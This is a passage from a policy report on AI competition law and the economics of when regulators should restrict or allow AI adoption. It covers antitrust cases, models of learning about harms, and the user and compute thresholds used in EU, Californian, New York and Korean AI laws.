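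This doctrine protects young rivals that threaten an existing monopoly. It would help less in a case like WhatsApp, where the rivals competed with Meta in a different market. In *Trinko* (2004), the US Supreme Court said that a company accused of extending its monopoly must have a dangerous probability of monopolising the second market. Meta AI was far from meeting that standard. An American plaintiff would have had to argue that chatbots threatened WhatsApp itself, for example because people might one day use them to send messages.

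### What happened when authorities waited

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reviewed Facebook's purchase of Instagram in 2012 and let it go ahead. Instagram then had about a dozen employees and no revenue. Eight years later the agency sued to undo Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, relying partly on messages in which Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, discussed neutralising a potential competitor.

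By the time the agency lost in November 2025, posts from friends took up only 17 per cent of people's time on Facebook and 7 per cent on Instagram. Much of the rest went on videos from strangers, which put Meta in competition with TikTok and YouTube. The agency appealed in January 2026.

The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020 and won in August 2024, but the market had changed before the court decided on a remedy. AI chatbots had played little part in the trial, but they dominated the later hearings on remedies. In September 2025 the judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or stop paying for default placement. One reason was that ChatGPT and similar products had begun to compete for the questions people used to type into Google.

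He did forbid exclusive distribution deals and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. The ban also covers Gemini, to stop Google from securing the market for AI assistants the way it secured search. Although the remedy as a whole came very late, this part intervenes early. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

People who want authorities to act early and people who want them to wait can each find support in these cases:

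| Case | Reading in favour of acting early | Reading in favour of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| ImmoScout | Courts stopped a harmful discount before rivals had collapsed | ImmoScout was strong enough for ordinary dominance law |
| WhatsApp | Small assistants regained a route to customers while the market was still open | The order helps OpenAI, the market leader, against a challenger |
| FTC v. Meta | Blocking the Instagram deal in 2012 would have been simple, and thirteen years later no remedy was available | TikTok became a serious competitor without an authority's help |
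| Google search | Google kept its monopoly for years while the case was pending | ChatGPT did more to challenge Google than the lawsuit did |

None of these readings can be proved, because nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. TikTok's success, for example, does not show what an independent Instagram would have become. A cautious regulator should also worry that, in both examples of waiting, competition came from a new kind of product that no authority had planned for or could have sped up. Waiting ten or fifteen years for a market to reopen may be acceptable in competition policy, but if an AI product causes harm that outlasts the product, that harm will build up throughout the wait.

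### The case against acting early

In *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, Barnett (2026) compares competition authorities to the police in the film *Minority Report*, who arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed. He argues that leaders in digital markets often fall suddenly. Nokia's Symbian, for example, ran 37 per cent of the world's mobile phones in early 2009 and 4 per cent five years later, after Google gave phone makers Android.

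Barnett doubts that the generative AI market will tip towards a single dominant firm. OpenAI faces several well-funded rivals, some of which give their models away. Developers can also specialise in one industry or task, which leaves room for more than one winner. His earlier *The Case Against Preemptive Antitrust in the Generative Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem* concluded that technically competitive newcomers can generally get the funding, chips and computing they need.

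Much of that money comes from the companies that authorities are most worried about. Barnett counts 648 AI investments by 13 large technology firms between July 2019 and December 2025. The total includes some companies several times. Five of the firms invested in the model developer AI21, for example. But this overlap supports his point that these investors usually hold minority stakes alongside others and don't control the start-ups. He warns that if authorities discourage such deals, fewer start-ups will be able to enter the market.

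The International Center for Law & Economics' *Don’t Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line* applies this argument to the WhatsApp measures in the EU, Italy and Brazil. It points out that OpenAI is the most visible leader in consumer AI, so restraining the older technology giants could remove the competition that keeps it in check. This is the best argument against the Commission's WhatsApp order, because Meta AI is a challenger to ChatGPT and the order gives ChatGPT free access to Meta's users. The Commission could have reserved free access for small companies such as Luzia, which needed it most, but it gave everyone the same terms.

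Barnett's history is less reassuring than he suggests, because a market can change leaders and still leave customers with little choice for years at a time. Android displaced Symbian but then became dominant itself, and in 2018 the Commission fined Google €4.3 billion for using Android to protect its search engine.

Some parts of the AI industry are also more concentrated than others. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue that parts of the supply chain are already monopolies or oligopolies, and Barnett himself finds chips and cloud computing more concentrated than applications. Slawson warns in *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* that companies which dominate concentrated markets could use that power to win the generative AI market, whether or not their AI is the best. If so, an authority can start from an existing monopoly,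 as the Commission did with WhatsApp, rather than having to predict a future one.

Much of what Barnett calls pre-crime enforcement is also only scrutiny. In January 2024 the FTC ordered several companies to provide information about their AI partnerships, which they were free to continue. In the Google case, the government first wanted Google to give up its stakes in AI developers, but by March 2025 it was asking only that Google report new stakes. Reporting is a burden, and a long investigation may deter some investors, but neither stops a start-up from raising money.

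Barnett accepts that intervention can be justified when a company uses an anticompetitive strategy to exclude rivals that are at least as efficient. The WhatsApp ban arguably meets that standard. It removed assistants that people were already using and left only Meta's, and the Commission did not accept Meta's technical explanation. Barnett's warning applies more strongly to orders that block an investment or break up a partnership. A start-up that loses its funding may fail before an appeal court rules that the authority was wrong, whereas Meta could start charging again within days of winning its appeal.

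An AI market may also tip without any unfair conduct. Section 20(3a) and interim measures can't help then, because there is no such conduct to stop. The EU could still designate a firm as an emerging gatekeeper if its product fits one of the listed services and already has enough users to be an important gateway.

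## Weigh acting now against waiting to learn more

A regulator with the power to restrict a product early must still decide whether to do so or wait for more evidence. Several economists have recently modelled this choice for AI, and their advice ranges from delaying adoption for decades to speeding it up. They differ mainly because they make different assumptions about where the evidence comes from and whether people can stop using the product later.

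### The value of keeping options open

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that people who expect to learn more should be reluctant to do anything irreversible. Arrow and Fisher wrote about developing natural areas. A government that preserves a forest this year can still clear it next year, but it can't quickly restore a forest it has cleared. Preserving the forest therefore has an extra value, called option value, that can outweigh a small advantage from clearing it now.

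Suppose an AI product brings benefits worth 1 in each of two periods. There is a 20 per cent chance that it is harmful, in which case it does damage worth 4 in each period, for a net loss of 3. The regulator values benefits and damage in the second period at 0.9 times those in the first. Before discounting, the product is worth 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.2 per period on average, so a regulator who could never learn more would allow it.

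| Decision | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Allow it now, with no way back | 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 | 0.38 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then allow it | 0.9 × 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Wait, learn the truth, allow it only if safe | 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 | 0.72 |
| Allow it now, learn the truth from use, withdraw it if harmful | 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 | 0.92 |
| Ban it permanently | – | 0 |

If adoption is irreversible, waiting is worth almost twice as much as allowing the product now if the wait reveals the truth, but less than half as much if it reveals nothing. If people can easily stop using the product, it is better to allow it now and learn from its use.

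The last row of the table shows that regulation can be irreversible too. A temporary ban is worth 0.72 if it leads to the right decision, but nothing if politicians never lift it. Rinehart (2025) argues in *The Value of Waiting* that regulators also hold an option, because they can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know more. He thinks waiting is often the best response to a new technology, and points out that existing American laws on discrimination, consumer protection and product recalls already apply to AI.

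However, waiting preserves Rinehart's option only until adoption passes the point of no return. After that, the regulator can still restrict the product but can't undo the harm. One way to keep open the choice between restricting and allowing the product is a restriction that ends on a fixed date unless the regulator renews it. This limits adoption in the meantime without making the restriction permanent.

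### The cost of each error

A regulator also has to decide how much weight to give false alarms and missed harms, which option value doesn't settle. In *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984), the law professor Frank Easterbrook, later a US federal judge, argued that competition law should be more tolerant of missed harms than of false alarms. A monopolist's high prices attract competitors, who eventually bring prices down. But if a court wrongly condemns a useful business practice, every firm has to give it up, and competition can't correct the mistake.

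Easterbrook's argument depends on the harm correcting itself, as when customers notice that a chatbot gives bad tax advice and leave. It doesn't apply to a harm that outlasts the product, such as a lost skill, because nobody makes money by restoring the skill until someone is willing to pay for it.

*Unlocking Digital Competition* (2019), a review for the British government by a panel led by the economist Jason Furman, recommended that the competition authority weigh the size of a merger's possible harm as well as its likelihood. Suppose a merger has a 20 per cent chance of costing consumers £1 billion and an 80 per cent chance of saving them £100 million. The merger will probably save consumers money, but on average it costs them £120 million, so the authority should block it.

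If p is the probability that a product is harmful, H the net loss if it is, and B the net benefit if it isn't, a restriction is worthwhile on average when

p × H > (1 − p) × B

The break-even probability is B/(B + H). For the AI product above, it is 1/(1 + 3), or 25 per cent. If the possible loss were 99 times the benefit, the break-even probability would be 1 per cent. Easterbrook and the Furman panel could both accept this formula and still disagree about H, because Easterbrook expected markets to keep the loss from a missed harm small.

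The formula assumes that the regulator decides once and learns nothing afterward. A regulator who expects better evidence also has to consider how it will arrive. Some evidence builds up with time and testing, however few people use the product (learning by waiting), while other evidence comes only from real use, and faster with more use (learning by doing).

### If time brings the evidence

The best-known economic argument for slow adoption is in Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, each of an economy's many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If the disaster happens, some sectors that have switched can't go back.

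Society learns only by waiting. Each year without a disaster makes a future disaster less likely, whether one sector has adopted the technology or all of them have. In the simplest version, where the two technologies are equally suited to every sector, a sector should switch when

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − G)]

The left side is the extra output the sector gains now, where N is its output with the new technology and O its output with the old one. The right side is the loss it risks. The probability that a disaster is coming is μ, the yearly rate at which it would then arrive is λ, and the chance that the sector would be stuck with the new technology is η. The square brackets contain the losses from then on if the sector is stuck, which are the old output it could have returned to and damage of δ times its new output, where δ is greater than 1. Dividing by the discount rate ρ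 minus a growth rate, g for the old technology or G for the new one, converts a growing yearly amount into a single present value.

Acemoglu and Lensman put the probability of disaster at 20 per cent. This is twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also wanted to include less extreme harms. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors that have switched can't go back, and the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. The discount rate is 4 per cent and the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year. They try two growth rates for the new one. Solving their rule year by year gives these dates:

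| Years until the new technology should reach | If it improves by 2.6% a year | If it improves by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| The first sectors | 18 | 9 |
| Half of all sectors | 35 | 48 |
| All sectors | 43 | 59 |

Acemoglu and Lensman describe two cases, one in which full adoption takes about 40 years and another in which it takes almost 60. By year 40 the probability of a disaster has fallen from 20 to about 3 per cent, so the last and most dangerous sectors can adopt the technology.

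A better technology should take longer to spread because the damage it does grows with its abilities. If damage starts at 1 a year and grows at 2.6 per cent, its present value is 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about 71. At 3.8 per cent growth, it is 500. The future benefits are larger too, but most of them lie far ahead, so a sector loses little of them by starting a few years later. Early on, though, the extra output matters more, so the better technology reaches its first sectors sooner.

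This result depends on whether the damage grows as the technology improves. In an appendix to their 2023 working paper, Acemoglu and Lensman assume it stays fixed. Faster technological growth then calls for faster adoption, and adoption is much quicker overall. Even when the damage grows with the technology, faster technological growth speeds up adoption in sectors where the damage is smaller than the output. Acemoglu and Lensman argue that many feared harms from AI do grow with its abilities, since a system that writes better also writes better disinformation. The cost of retraining a doctor doesn't obviously rise with AI's abilities.

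The result is even more sensitive to reversibility. If 5 per cent of sectors could not switch back, instead of 50, the same rule would allow full adoption after about 15 years for the slower technology and 24 for the faster one. Regulators can therefore safely let a product spread sooner if they make it easier to abandon, for example by paying some clinics to keep working without AI.

The dates deserve little weight, since nobody has measured the chance of a disaster or the share of sectors that would be stuck. The model also assumes AI starts out no better than the technology it replaces, so delay gives up little.

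### Letting low-risk uses go first

Companies in Acemoglu and Lensman's model adopt the new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform, so the platform would adopt AI before companies whose use of it is harmless.

A tax that is the same in every sector slows adoption everywhere but can't change this order. Separate taxes for each sector could, but the government would need to know the damage in each one in detail. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a simpler policy, which they call a regulatory sandbox. Sectors where the possible damage is below some limit may use the technology immediately, and the others must wait until a set date. Setting the limit too high lets dangerous uses start early, and setting it too low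 delays harmless ones.

Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some combination of limit and date is always better than leaving companies alone, as long as companies bear less than the full damage. This result and the 40- and 60-year estimates are the same in the working paper and the published article. The proof doesn't guarantee that a real regulator would choose a good combination, but it requires only a rough ranking of uses by possible damage. Acemoglu and Lensman see the high-risk category in the EU's AI Act as a similar approach.

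"Sandbox" more often means a trial under a regulator's supervision, which Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) recommend in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. Under their proposal, the regulator first decides whether a system can go on sale immediately or must go through a trial, and then uses the trial results to release or withdraw it. They find that taxes alone can't achieve the best outcome, partly because a regulator can't observe how risky developers think their own system is.

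### If only use brings the evidence

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same rate however few people use the technology, though they acknowledge that early use might speed up learning. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows that this assumption matters a great deal. In its model, a regulator discovers a harm only through use. If 30 per cent of potential users adopt a harmful product in the first period, the regulator has a 30 per cent chance of discovering the harm before the second.

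The two-period product from the start of this section fits his model, with a benefit of 1, damage of 4 and a discount factor of 0.9. Let μ now be the probability that the product is harmful. If everyone adopts it in the first period, the regulator learns the truth. When adoption is reversible, the expected value is

(1 − 4μ) + 0.9 × (1 − μ) = 1.9 − 4.9μ

This is positive as long as μ is below 1.9/4.9, or about 0.39. Without learning, the regulator would allow the product only if μ were at most 0.25. When μ is between 0.25 and 0.39, the regulator should allow the product even though it expects more harm than good in the first period, because what it learns is worth more than the expected loss.

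When adoption is irreversible, learning has a price, because everyone who helps to reveal a harm is then stuck with it. Let x be the share of people who adopt in the first period. The second period can go three ways:

- The product is safe, with probability 1 − μ. Everyone adopts it, for a gain of 1.
- It is harmful and the regulator discovers this, with probability μx. Nobody else may adopt it, but the first adopters lose 3x.
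- It is harmful and nobody notices, with probability μ(1 − x). Everyone adopts it, for a loss of 3.

The total expected value is

x(1 − 4μ) + 0.9 × [(1 − μ) − 3μx² − 3μ(1 − x)]

and it is highest at

x = 1/2 + (1 − 4μ)/(5.4μ)

If the formula gives more than 1, everyone should adopt.

| Probability of harm | Best first-period adoption if reversible | Best first-period adoption if irreversible |
|---|---|---|
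| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 15% | 100% | 99% |
| 20% | 100% | 69% |
| 25% | 100% | 50% |
| 30% | 100% | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | 0 |

With irreversible adoption, everyone should get the product only if the probability of harm is below about 0.15. Above about 0.29, nobody should get it, because the value of what people would learn no longer outweighs the expected losses. The formulas in Gans's January 2024 draft would give a cutoff of 0.61 instead of 0.39 for reversible adoption, and an adoption level of 94 per cent instead of 69 per cent for irreversible adoption when the probability of harm is 0.2. Those formulas don't follow from the draft's payoffs and appear to contain errors. Gans's general conclusion doesn't depend on them, and he kept it in the version published in *Economic Policy* in 2025. He concludes that if people learn about harms only through use, faster adoption is generally better, especially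 when they can reverse it.

Gans also considers laboratory testing. Suppose that adoption is irreversible, the probability of harm is 0.2, and the regulator learns about the harm from tests instead of from use. Each additional user in the first period then brings an expected gain of 0.2 and an expected loss of 0.54 (0.9 × 0.2 × 3) times the chance that the tests discover the harm. The regulator should therefore keep the product off the market during testing only if that chance is above about 37 per cent (0.2/0.54).

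So Acemoglu and Lensman are right when testing can reveal the harm, and Gans is right otherwise. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's study, concludes that the reason to pause is to learn during the pause. A regulator who proposes a pause should be able to say which tests will take place and what results would end it.

A regulator can also reduce the damage in advance. If better protection for users cut the damage in the example from 4 to 2, full irreversible adoption would be worthwhile up to a probability of about 0.34 instead of 0.15. For AI, Gans suggests spending on education, social security and defences against cyberattacks, and supporting alternative designs so people have something to switch to.

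### What a small trial can teach

Small trials can reveal many harms much more easily than Gans's model suggests. In the model, 1 per cent adoption gives only a 1 per cent chance of discovering a harm. But if a product seriously injures one user in 1,000, a trial with 3,000 users has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one victim (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰). In a country with 10 million potential users, that is 0.03 per cent adoption. If the injury also has other common causes, investigators would need more people and a comparison group.

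Such a trial changes the decision. Suppose it has a 95 per cent chance of revealing a harm and involves so few people that its own costs are negligible. At a 20 per cent probability of harm, running the trial first and then allowing the product if nothing turns up is worth

0.9 × (0.8 − 0.2 × 0.05 × 3) = 0.69

If adoption is irreversible, the best result without a trial is only 0.43, which comes from letting 69 per cent of people adopt the product. Delaying is then better, even though the evidence comes from people using the product. If adoption is reversible, letting everyone adopt the product is still better than delaying, with a result of 0.92, because people get the benefits sooner.

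People who disagree strongly about the risk of an AI product can still agree to run a reliable trial. If adoption is irreversible, the trial is the best choice for anyone who puts the probability of harm between about 15 and 87 per cent.

In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommends more small-scale experiments to identify harms while it is still possible to limit the damage. But trials miss some harms. A trial at three banks can't show what happens when half of all banks depend on the same AI supplier. A six-month trial can't reveal a loss of skill that takes five years to develop, however many people take part. In schools, Gans notes, AI may reduce students' motivation by undermining assessment but also give them new ways to learn, so the overall effect may appear only once teachers and students have adapted.

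### A limit on the speed of growth

Regulators often don't know whether evidence will come from time or from use, and the company they regulate may know more than they do. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models this situation. In each period, a company decides how far to expand a technology, and it can't reverse the expansion later. The company learns both as time passes and as the technology grows. The regulator knows at most as much as the company and doesn't know how the company learns.

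The company is also more eager to expand than society would like, because it may gain more than its share if the technology succeeds or suffer less than its share if the technology does harm. The regulator can use taxes, caps or both, and it wants the rule that gives the best outcome in the worst case.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a simple rule achieves this. In each period, the regulator uses only its own evidence to work out how large it would let the technology become if it ran the company itself. It caps the technology at that size for the period and charges nothing below the cap. The cap moves as evidence arrives, so they call it an adaptive speed limit.

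In the irreversible example with a 20 per cent chance of harm, the cap would be 69 per cent of potential users in the first period. If no harm appeared, it would rise to 100 per cent in the second. If harm did appear, nobody else could adopt the product.

The proof first shows that no rule can guarantee a better result than the regulator making the decision itself, since the company may know nothing that the regulator doesn't. It then shows that the speed limit never does worse than that. If the company expands right up to the cap, the result is exactly what the regulator would have chosen. If it stays below the cap, it must have seen bad news or want to be able to stop in case bad news comes. Since the company is more eager to expand than society is, any reason for it to hold back is an even better reason for society to do so.

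A second theorem covers technologies with a finite number of possible sizes. It shows that, among rules with such a guarantee, this is the only one the regulator would never later want to replace. That matters because companies respond to the rule changes they expect. If a company thinks a large user base will persuade the regulator to relax a cap, it has a reason to grow quickly now.

The theorem covers only a single company and an irreversible technology, and it assumes that the regulator can enforce the cap. The cap is chosen to give the best worst-case outcome, so another rule might do better on average. The theorem also fails if the company is more cautious than society, for example because it fears lawsuits over a product whose benefits go mostly to other people. A company that stays below the cap for that reason may be withholding something useful, and the cap can't make it move faster.

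Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say what the limit should be for AI. To calculate one, a regulator would need estimates of the benefit, the harm and the speed of learning. But when a product is hard to withdraw and its maker is eager to expand, the theorem supports a cap that rises as evidence accumulates, because it gives a better guarantee than a fixed ceiling.

A speed limit can also give researchers time to make a technology safer, as Koh and Sanguanmoo note in an extension of their model. How much that time helps depends on what researchers can do with it. Gan (2026), a different economist from Gans, studies the most advanced AI developers in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. His figures come from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In his scenario, developers working at full speed take 18 months to build AI that outperforms top human experts, with a 75 per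 cent chance of catastrophe.

A regulator in Gan's scenario wants to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling and delay development by no more than 12 months. It can do both only if safety research is at least 0.57 times as productive as the figures suggest, and nobody has measured its productivity. If safety research is less productive than that, the regulator must accept more risk or a longer delay.

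### When competitors rush or hang back

A company's eagerness to expand depends partly on its competitors. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that can each release an AI product now or test it privately and release it later. A company can withdraw its product if it proves unsafe. A company that releases early keeps more than half of the market if both products prove safe.

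Suppose two companies each have a product with a 55 per cent chance of being unsafe. A safe product earns 1 per period, an unsafe one costs its maker 1, and private tests are perfect. A company that releases now, alone, expects to lose 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 in the first period. The two companies would earn the most in total if both tested first. But suppose the company that releases first keeps 80 per cent of the market, instead of 50, when both products are safe.

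If the two products' risks are independent, the probability that both are safe is 0.45², or about 20 per cent. The expected gain from going first is then 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06, which is less than the loss of 0.10, so a company will wait if it expects its competitor to wait. But if the competitor releases now, the two share the market and each loses only 0.05, so the company does better by releasing too. The companies may both wait or both rush, depending on what each expects of the other. Choi and colleagues attribute this kind of rush to fear of missing out.

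If the products are so similar that they are either both safe or both unsafe, the probability that both are safe rises to 45 per cent and the gain from going first rises to 0.135. Each company then releases immediately, regardless of what the other does. This is a concern for AI because language models from different companies already make many of the same mistakes.

Similar products can also cause the opposite problem. If one company's release reveals whether both products are safe, each company would like the other to take the risk. Suppose the chance of harm is 60 per cent, private tests catch three quarters of unsafe products, and the first company to release keeps only 55 per cent of the market. Each company then expects to earn 0.02 if it goes first, 0.18 if its competitor does, and about 0.07 if both wait. So both wait, although together they would earn more if one released now (0.20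 against 0.14).

Competition can make companies release AI too early, but it can also make them delay. They are more likely to rush when going first brings a large and lasting advantage. In that case, a waiting period that applies to all of them removes the fear that a competitor will release first. Companies are more likely to delay when the advantage is small and they can learn from each other's failures. The regulator could then organise a joint trial and publish the results, so that no company has to pay for knowledge that helps its competitors.

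Choi and colleagues also recommend making companies liable for harm, but for only part of it when consumers get much of a product's benefit. A company that paid for all the harm and received only part of the benefit would be too cautious. But liability can't remove the advantage of going first, so Choi and colleagues accept that direct regulation may still be necessary.

### Which facts decide between the models

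These models disagree much less once a regulator knows the following about a particular product:

| What to find out | Favours delay or a slow limit | Favours allowing use |
|---|---|---|
| What would reveal the harm? | Tests or a small trial | Only wide use |
| Could users stop? | Only at great cost | Quickly and cheaply |
| How large is the damage? | More than the benefit, and growing as the product improves | Less than the benefit, or fixed |
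| What would happen during a delay? | Someone would run tests or repair weaknesses | Nothing in particular |
| How does the company behave? | It gains by going first and pays for little of the damage | It is holding back until others have taken the risk |

Regulators should usually assess reversibility first, because the choice between acting and waiting depends heavily on it and because they can often investigate it before any harm has occurred. For instance, a regulator can ask a few hospitals to switch off an AI system for a week and see whether they cope. Establishing whether the probability of harm is 10 or 30 per cent is much harder.

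The regulator should next ask what observation would change its mind, and how many users and months it would need to make it. If 3,000 users over six months would be enough, there is little reason to let millions of people adopt a product that they can't easily give up.

The hardest case is an irreversible harm that only wide use can reveal. Neither a pause nor a trial will produce the evidence, and unrestricted growth may produce it too late. If the regulator thinks the harm is unlikely but possible, the best course in both Gans's model and Koh and Sanguanmoo's is to let the product grow in steps, allowing each step only if the last one produced no evidence of harm. This works only if the steps are far enough apart for harm to appear. If a harm takes two years to appear and the number of users doubles every nine months, more than six times as many people will be using the product by the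 time the regulator learns that it harmed the first group.

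## Choose what to count

An adoption trigger is useful only if the quantity it counts grows with the harm and an authority can measure that quantity in time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity, such as the computing power used to train a model, with a fixed value and subjects anyone above that value to more scrutiny. The quantity can be a property of the developer (its staff or revenue), the cost of building the model, the model's test results, or the model's impact (such as the number of users).

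Their default advice is to count whatever the rule is about. A rule meant to spare start-ups can use staff or revenue. A rule meant to stop models from helping hackers should use tests of hacking ability, and a rule about disruption from widespread use should count use. They then ask how early the quantity can be known, whether people agree on how to measure it, and whether an outsider can check it. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, but nobody can count users until after release, which is too late for duties about how the developer selects its training data.

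### Eight measures compared

| Measure | Harm it tracks | Who holds the data | How soon | How a company can game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users | Harm to individuals from a widely used product | The maker | Weeks, once the product is on sale | Leave out people who haven't logged in, or split the product in two |
| Business customers | Other firms' reliance on one supplier | The maker and its resellers | Weeks | Sell through a reseller, so that hundreds of customers become one |
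| Revenue | None directly; it shows who can afford to comply | The company | Up to a year late | Give the product away to gain users first |
| Market share | Loss of alternatives | No single firm; an authority must combine rivals' figures | Months | Argue that the market is wider |
| Share of a vulnerable group | Dependence or injury concentrated among a few people | Usually nobody, until someone runs a survey | Months | Avoid asking users their age |
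| Share of a critical function | Simultaneous failure | The banks, hospitals or utilities that do the work | Months, or weeks if they already report their suppliers | Supply the AI through a subcontractor |
| Training compute | Dangerous abilities, roughly | The developer and the owner of the data centre | Before training starts | Build on an existing model, or use more computing power when the model runs |
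| Tested capability | Harm that is complete on release | The developer and outside testers | After training, before release | Choose easy tests, or train the model to do badly on them |

Training compute and tested capability are suitable measures for models whose release nobody can undo, but they can't serve as adoption triggers because they don't change with the number of users.

Training compute is also only a rough guide to what a model can do. Bommasani and colleagues point out that developers keep finding ways to build equally good models with less of it, so any fixed threshold goes out of date. Ansari (2026) adds in *Beyond Training* that existing thresholds leave out the compute a model uses when it runs, which can make it considerably more capable. Both conclude that training compute works best as an easy first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look.

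Bommasani and colleagues warn that staff numbers and revenue can miss a small developer with an influential model, such as DeepSeek, and catch a huge company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI.

### What AI laws count

Most legislators have chosen quantities that are easy to look up. The table covers five AI laws as they stand in December 2026.

| Law | What it counts | What the threshold triggers |
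|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations of training compute | A presumption that the model poses systemic risk. Its maker must then test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents |
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | 10,000 registered business users in the EU | A presumption of wide reach, which the European Commission can weigh when deciding whether to add a model to the systemic-risk group |
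| California AI Transparency Act, for makers of generative AI | No minimum since 30 September 2026; previously 1 million monthly visitors or users | A free tool for checking whether the maker's system produced an image, video or recording, and a hidden label in each one |
| California AI Transparency Act, for large platforms | 2 million unique monthly users in the past 12 months | From January 2027, a duty to detect information about where content came from and show it to users |
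| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | A public report on each new model; above the revenue line, a published safety framework too |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same two tests | Similar reports and safety protocols |
| South Korea AI Basic Act, for foreign companies with no office there | 1 million daily users in Korea, 1 trillion won in total revenue, or 10 billion won in AI revenue | A duty to appoint a representative in Korea |
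| South Korea AI Basic Act, for the most advanced systems | At least 10²⁶ operations, with further conditions | Duties to assess and manage risks |

The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the legal text as of July 2026, makes training compute the only number that creates a presumption of systemic risk. The EU's figure of 10,000 business users comes from Annex XIII, which lists factors for the Commission to consider when it decides whether to designate a model as having systemic risk. The list also includes registered end-users but sets no number for them, according to the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Ten thousand businesses are about 0.03 per cent of those in the EU, so a model could reach that figure at very low adoption. The Commission would still have to decide that the model's impact matched that of the most advanced models.

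California's AI labelling law applied with a threshold of one million users for only 59 days. *Assembly Bill No. 853* (California Legislature, 2025) set 2 August 2026 as the date for makers of large generative AI systems to begin labelling their output. On 30 September, SB 1000 removed the user threshold with immediate effect (CalMatters, 2026). The law now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that the public can access in California.

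The threshold of a million monthly users was a poor match for the harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026) describes fake nude images of 16 pupils that circulated at one Californian middle school. An obscure app could produce such images as easily as a famous one, and each unlabelled fake can deceive people however few customers the app has. The old wording was also unclear, because it required a million monthly "visitors or users" and public access in California without specifying whether the million had to be Californians. The committee recorded no opposition to the bill, although the industry group TechNet wanted an exemption for services sold to businesses.

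The drawback of removing the threshold is that a student who puts a home-made image generator online now has the same basic duties as Google, and a violation can cost $5,000 a day. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that SB 1000 reduces this burden by letting makers send users to somebody else's checking tool. SB 1000 keeps the threshold of 2 million users for platforms, where it makes more sense because a fake image on a large platform reaches more people.

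New York changed its measure before its law took effect. The RAISE Act originally covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for one advanced model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended version instead applies its fuller duties to developers that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, the same test that California's SB 53 uses.

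Both laws test training compute first, so they don't cover a supermarket chain that is trying out a chatbot. But a small developer with a powerful and popular model escapes the fuller duties until its revenue reaches the threshold. Revenue is also slow to reflect adoption. A developer that earns $490 million in 2026 stays below the threshold for all of 2027, even if its product becomes two or three times as popular that year.

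South Korea's user test comes closer to measuring habit, because it uses the average number of daily users over the last three months of the year. Someone who opens an app once a month adds one to a monthly count but only about a thirtieth to a daily average. A million daily users is about 2 per cent of the country's population.

None of these laws counts use within a vulnerable group, or the share of an essential service that depends on one model. Their thresholds mostly trigger scrutiny, and a rough measure may be good enough for that, but a threshold that triggers restriction needs a measure closer to the harm.

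### The denominator problem

Suppose a country has 50 million people aged 13 or over, and 1 million of them use a companion chatbot. Overall adoption is 2 per cent. But the country has 500,000 teenagers who often feel lonely, the group most likely to become dependent on the chatbot, and 200,000 of them use it. Adoption in that group is 40 per cent.

Adoption can also be concentrated in one place. Suppose 20,000 of the country's 1 million landlords, again 2 per cent, let one algorithm set their rents. If 7,000 of them are in a city with 10,000 landlords, 70 per cent of that city's landlords use the algorithm. People who have to live there gain nothing from landlords elsewhere setting their own rents.

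Adoption within a group follows from three numbers:

adoption in the group = overall adoption × (group's share of users ÷ group's share of the population)

Lonely teenagers make up 20 per cent of the chatbot's users and 1 per cent of the population. If 2 per cent of the population uses the chatbot, then 2% × (20 ÷ 1) = 40% of lonely teenagers use it.

An authority can also use the formula to decide whom to survey. A random survey of 1,000 people would include about 10 lonely teenagers, of whom 4 would use the chatbot, too few to conclude much from. A random survey of 1,000 of the chatbot's users would include about 200 lonely teenagers. If the authority knew from health surveys how many lonely teenagers the country had, it could then estimate adoption among them at between about 35 and 45 per cent. It would need the maker's help to reach a random sample of users, which it could reasonably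 demand under a duty of scrutiny.

The denominator can also be too small, which makes adoption look high. Almost any product has 100 per cent adoption in some small enough group. An authority should therefore name the group before it sees the figures, and be able to explain why those people are more likely to suffer harm. For rents, the right group is the flats that compete for the same tenants. The authority should also count flats instead of landlords, since one landlord may own two flats and another 2,000.

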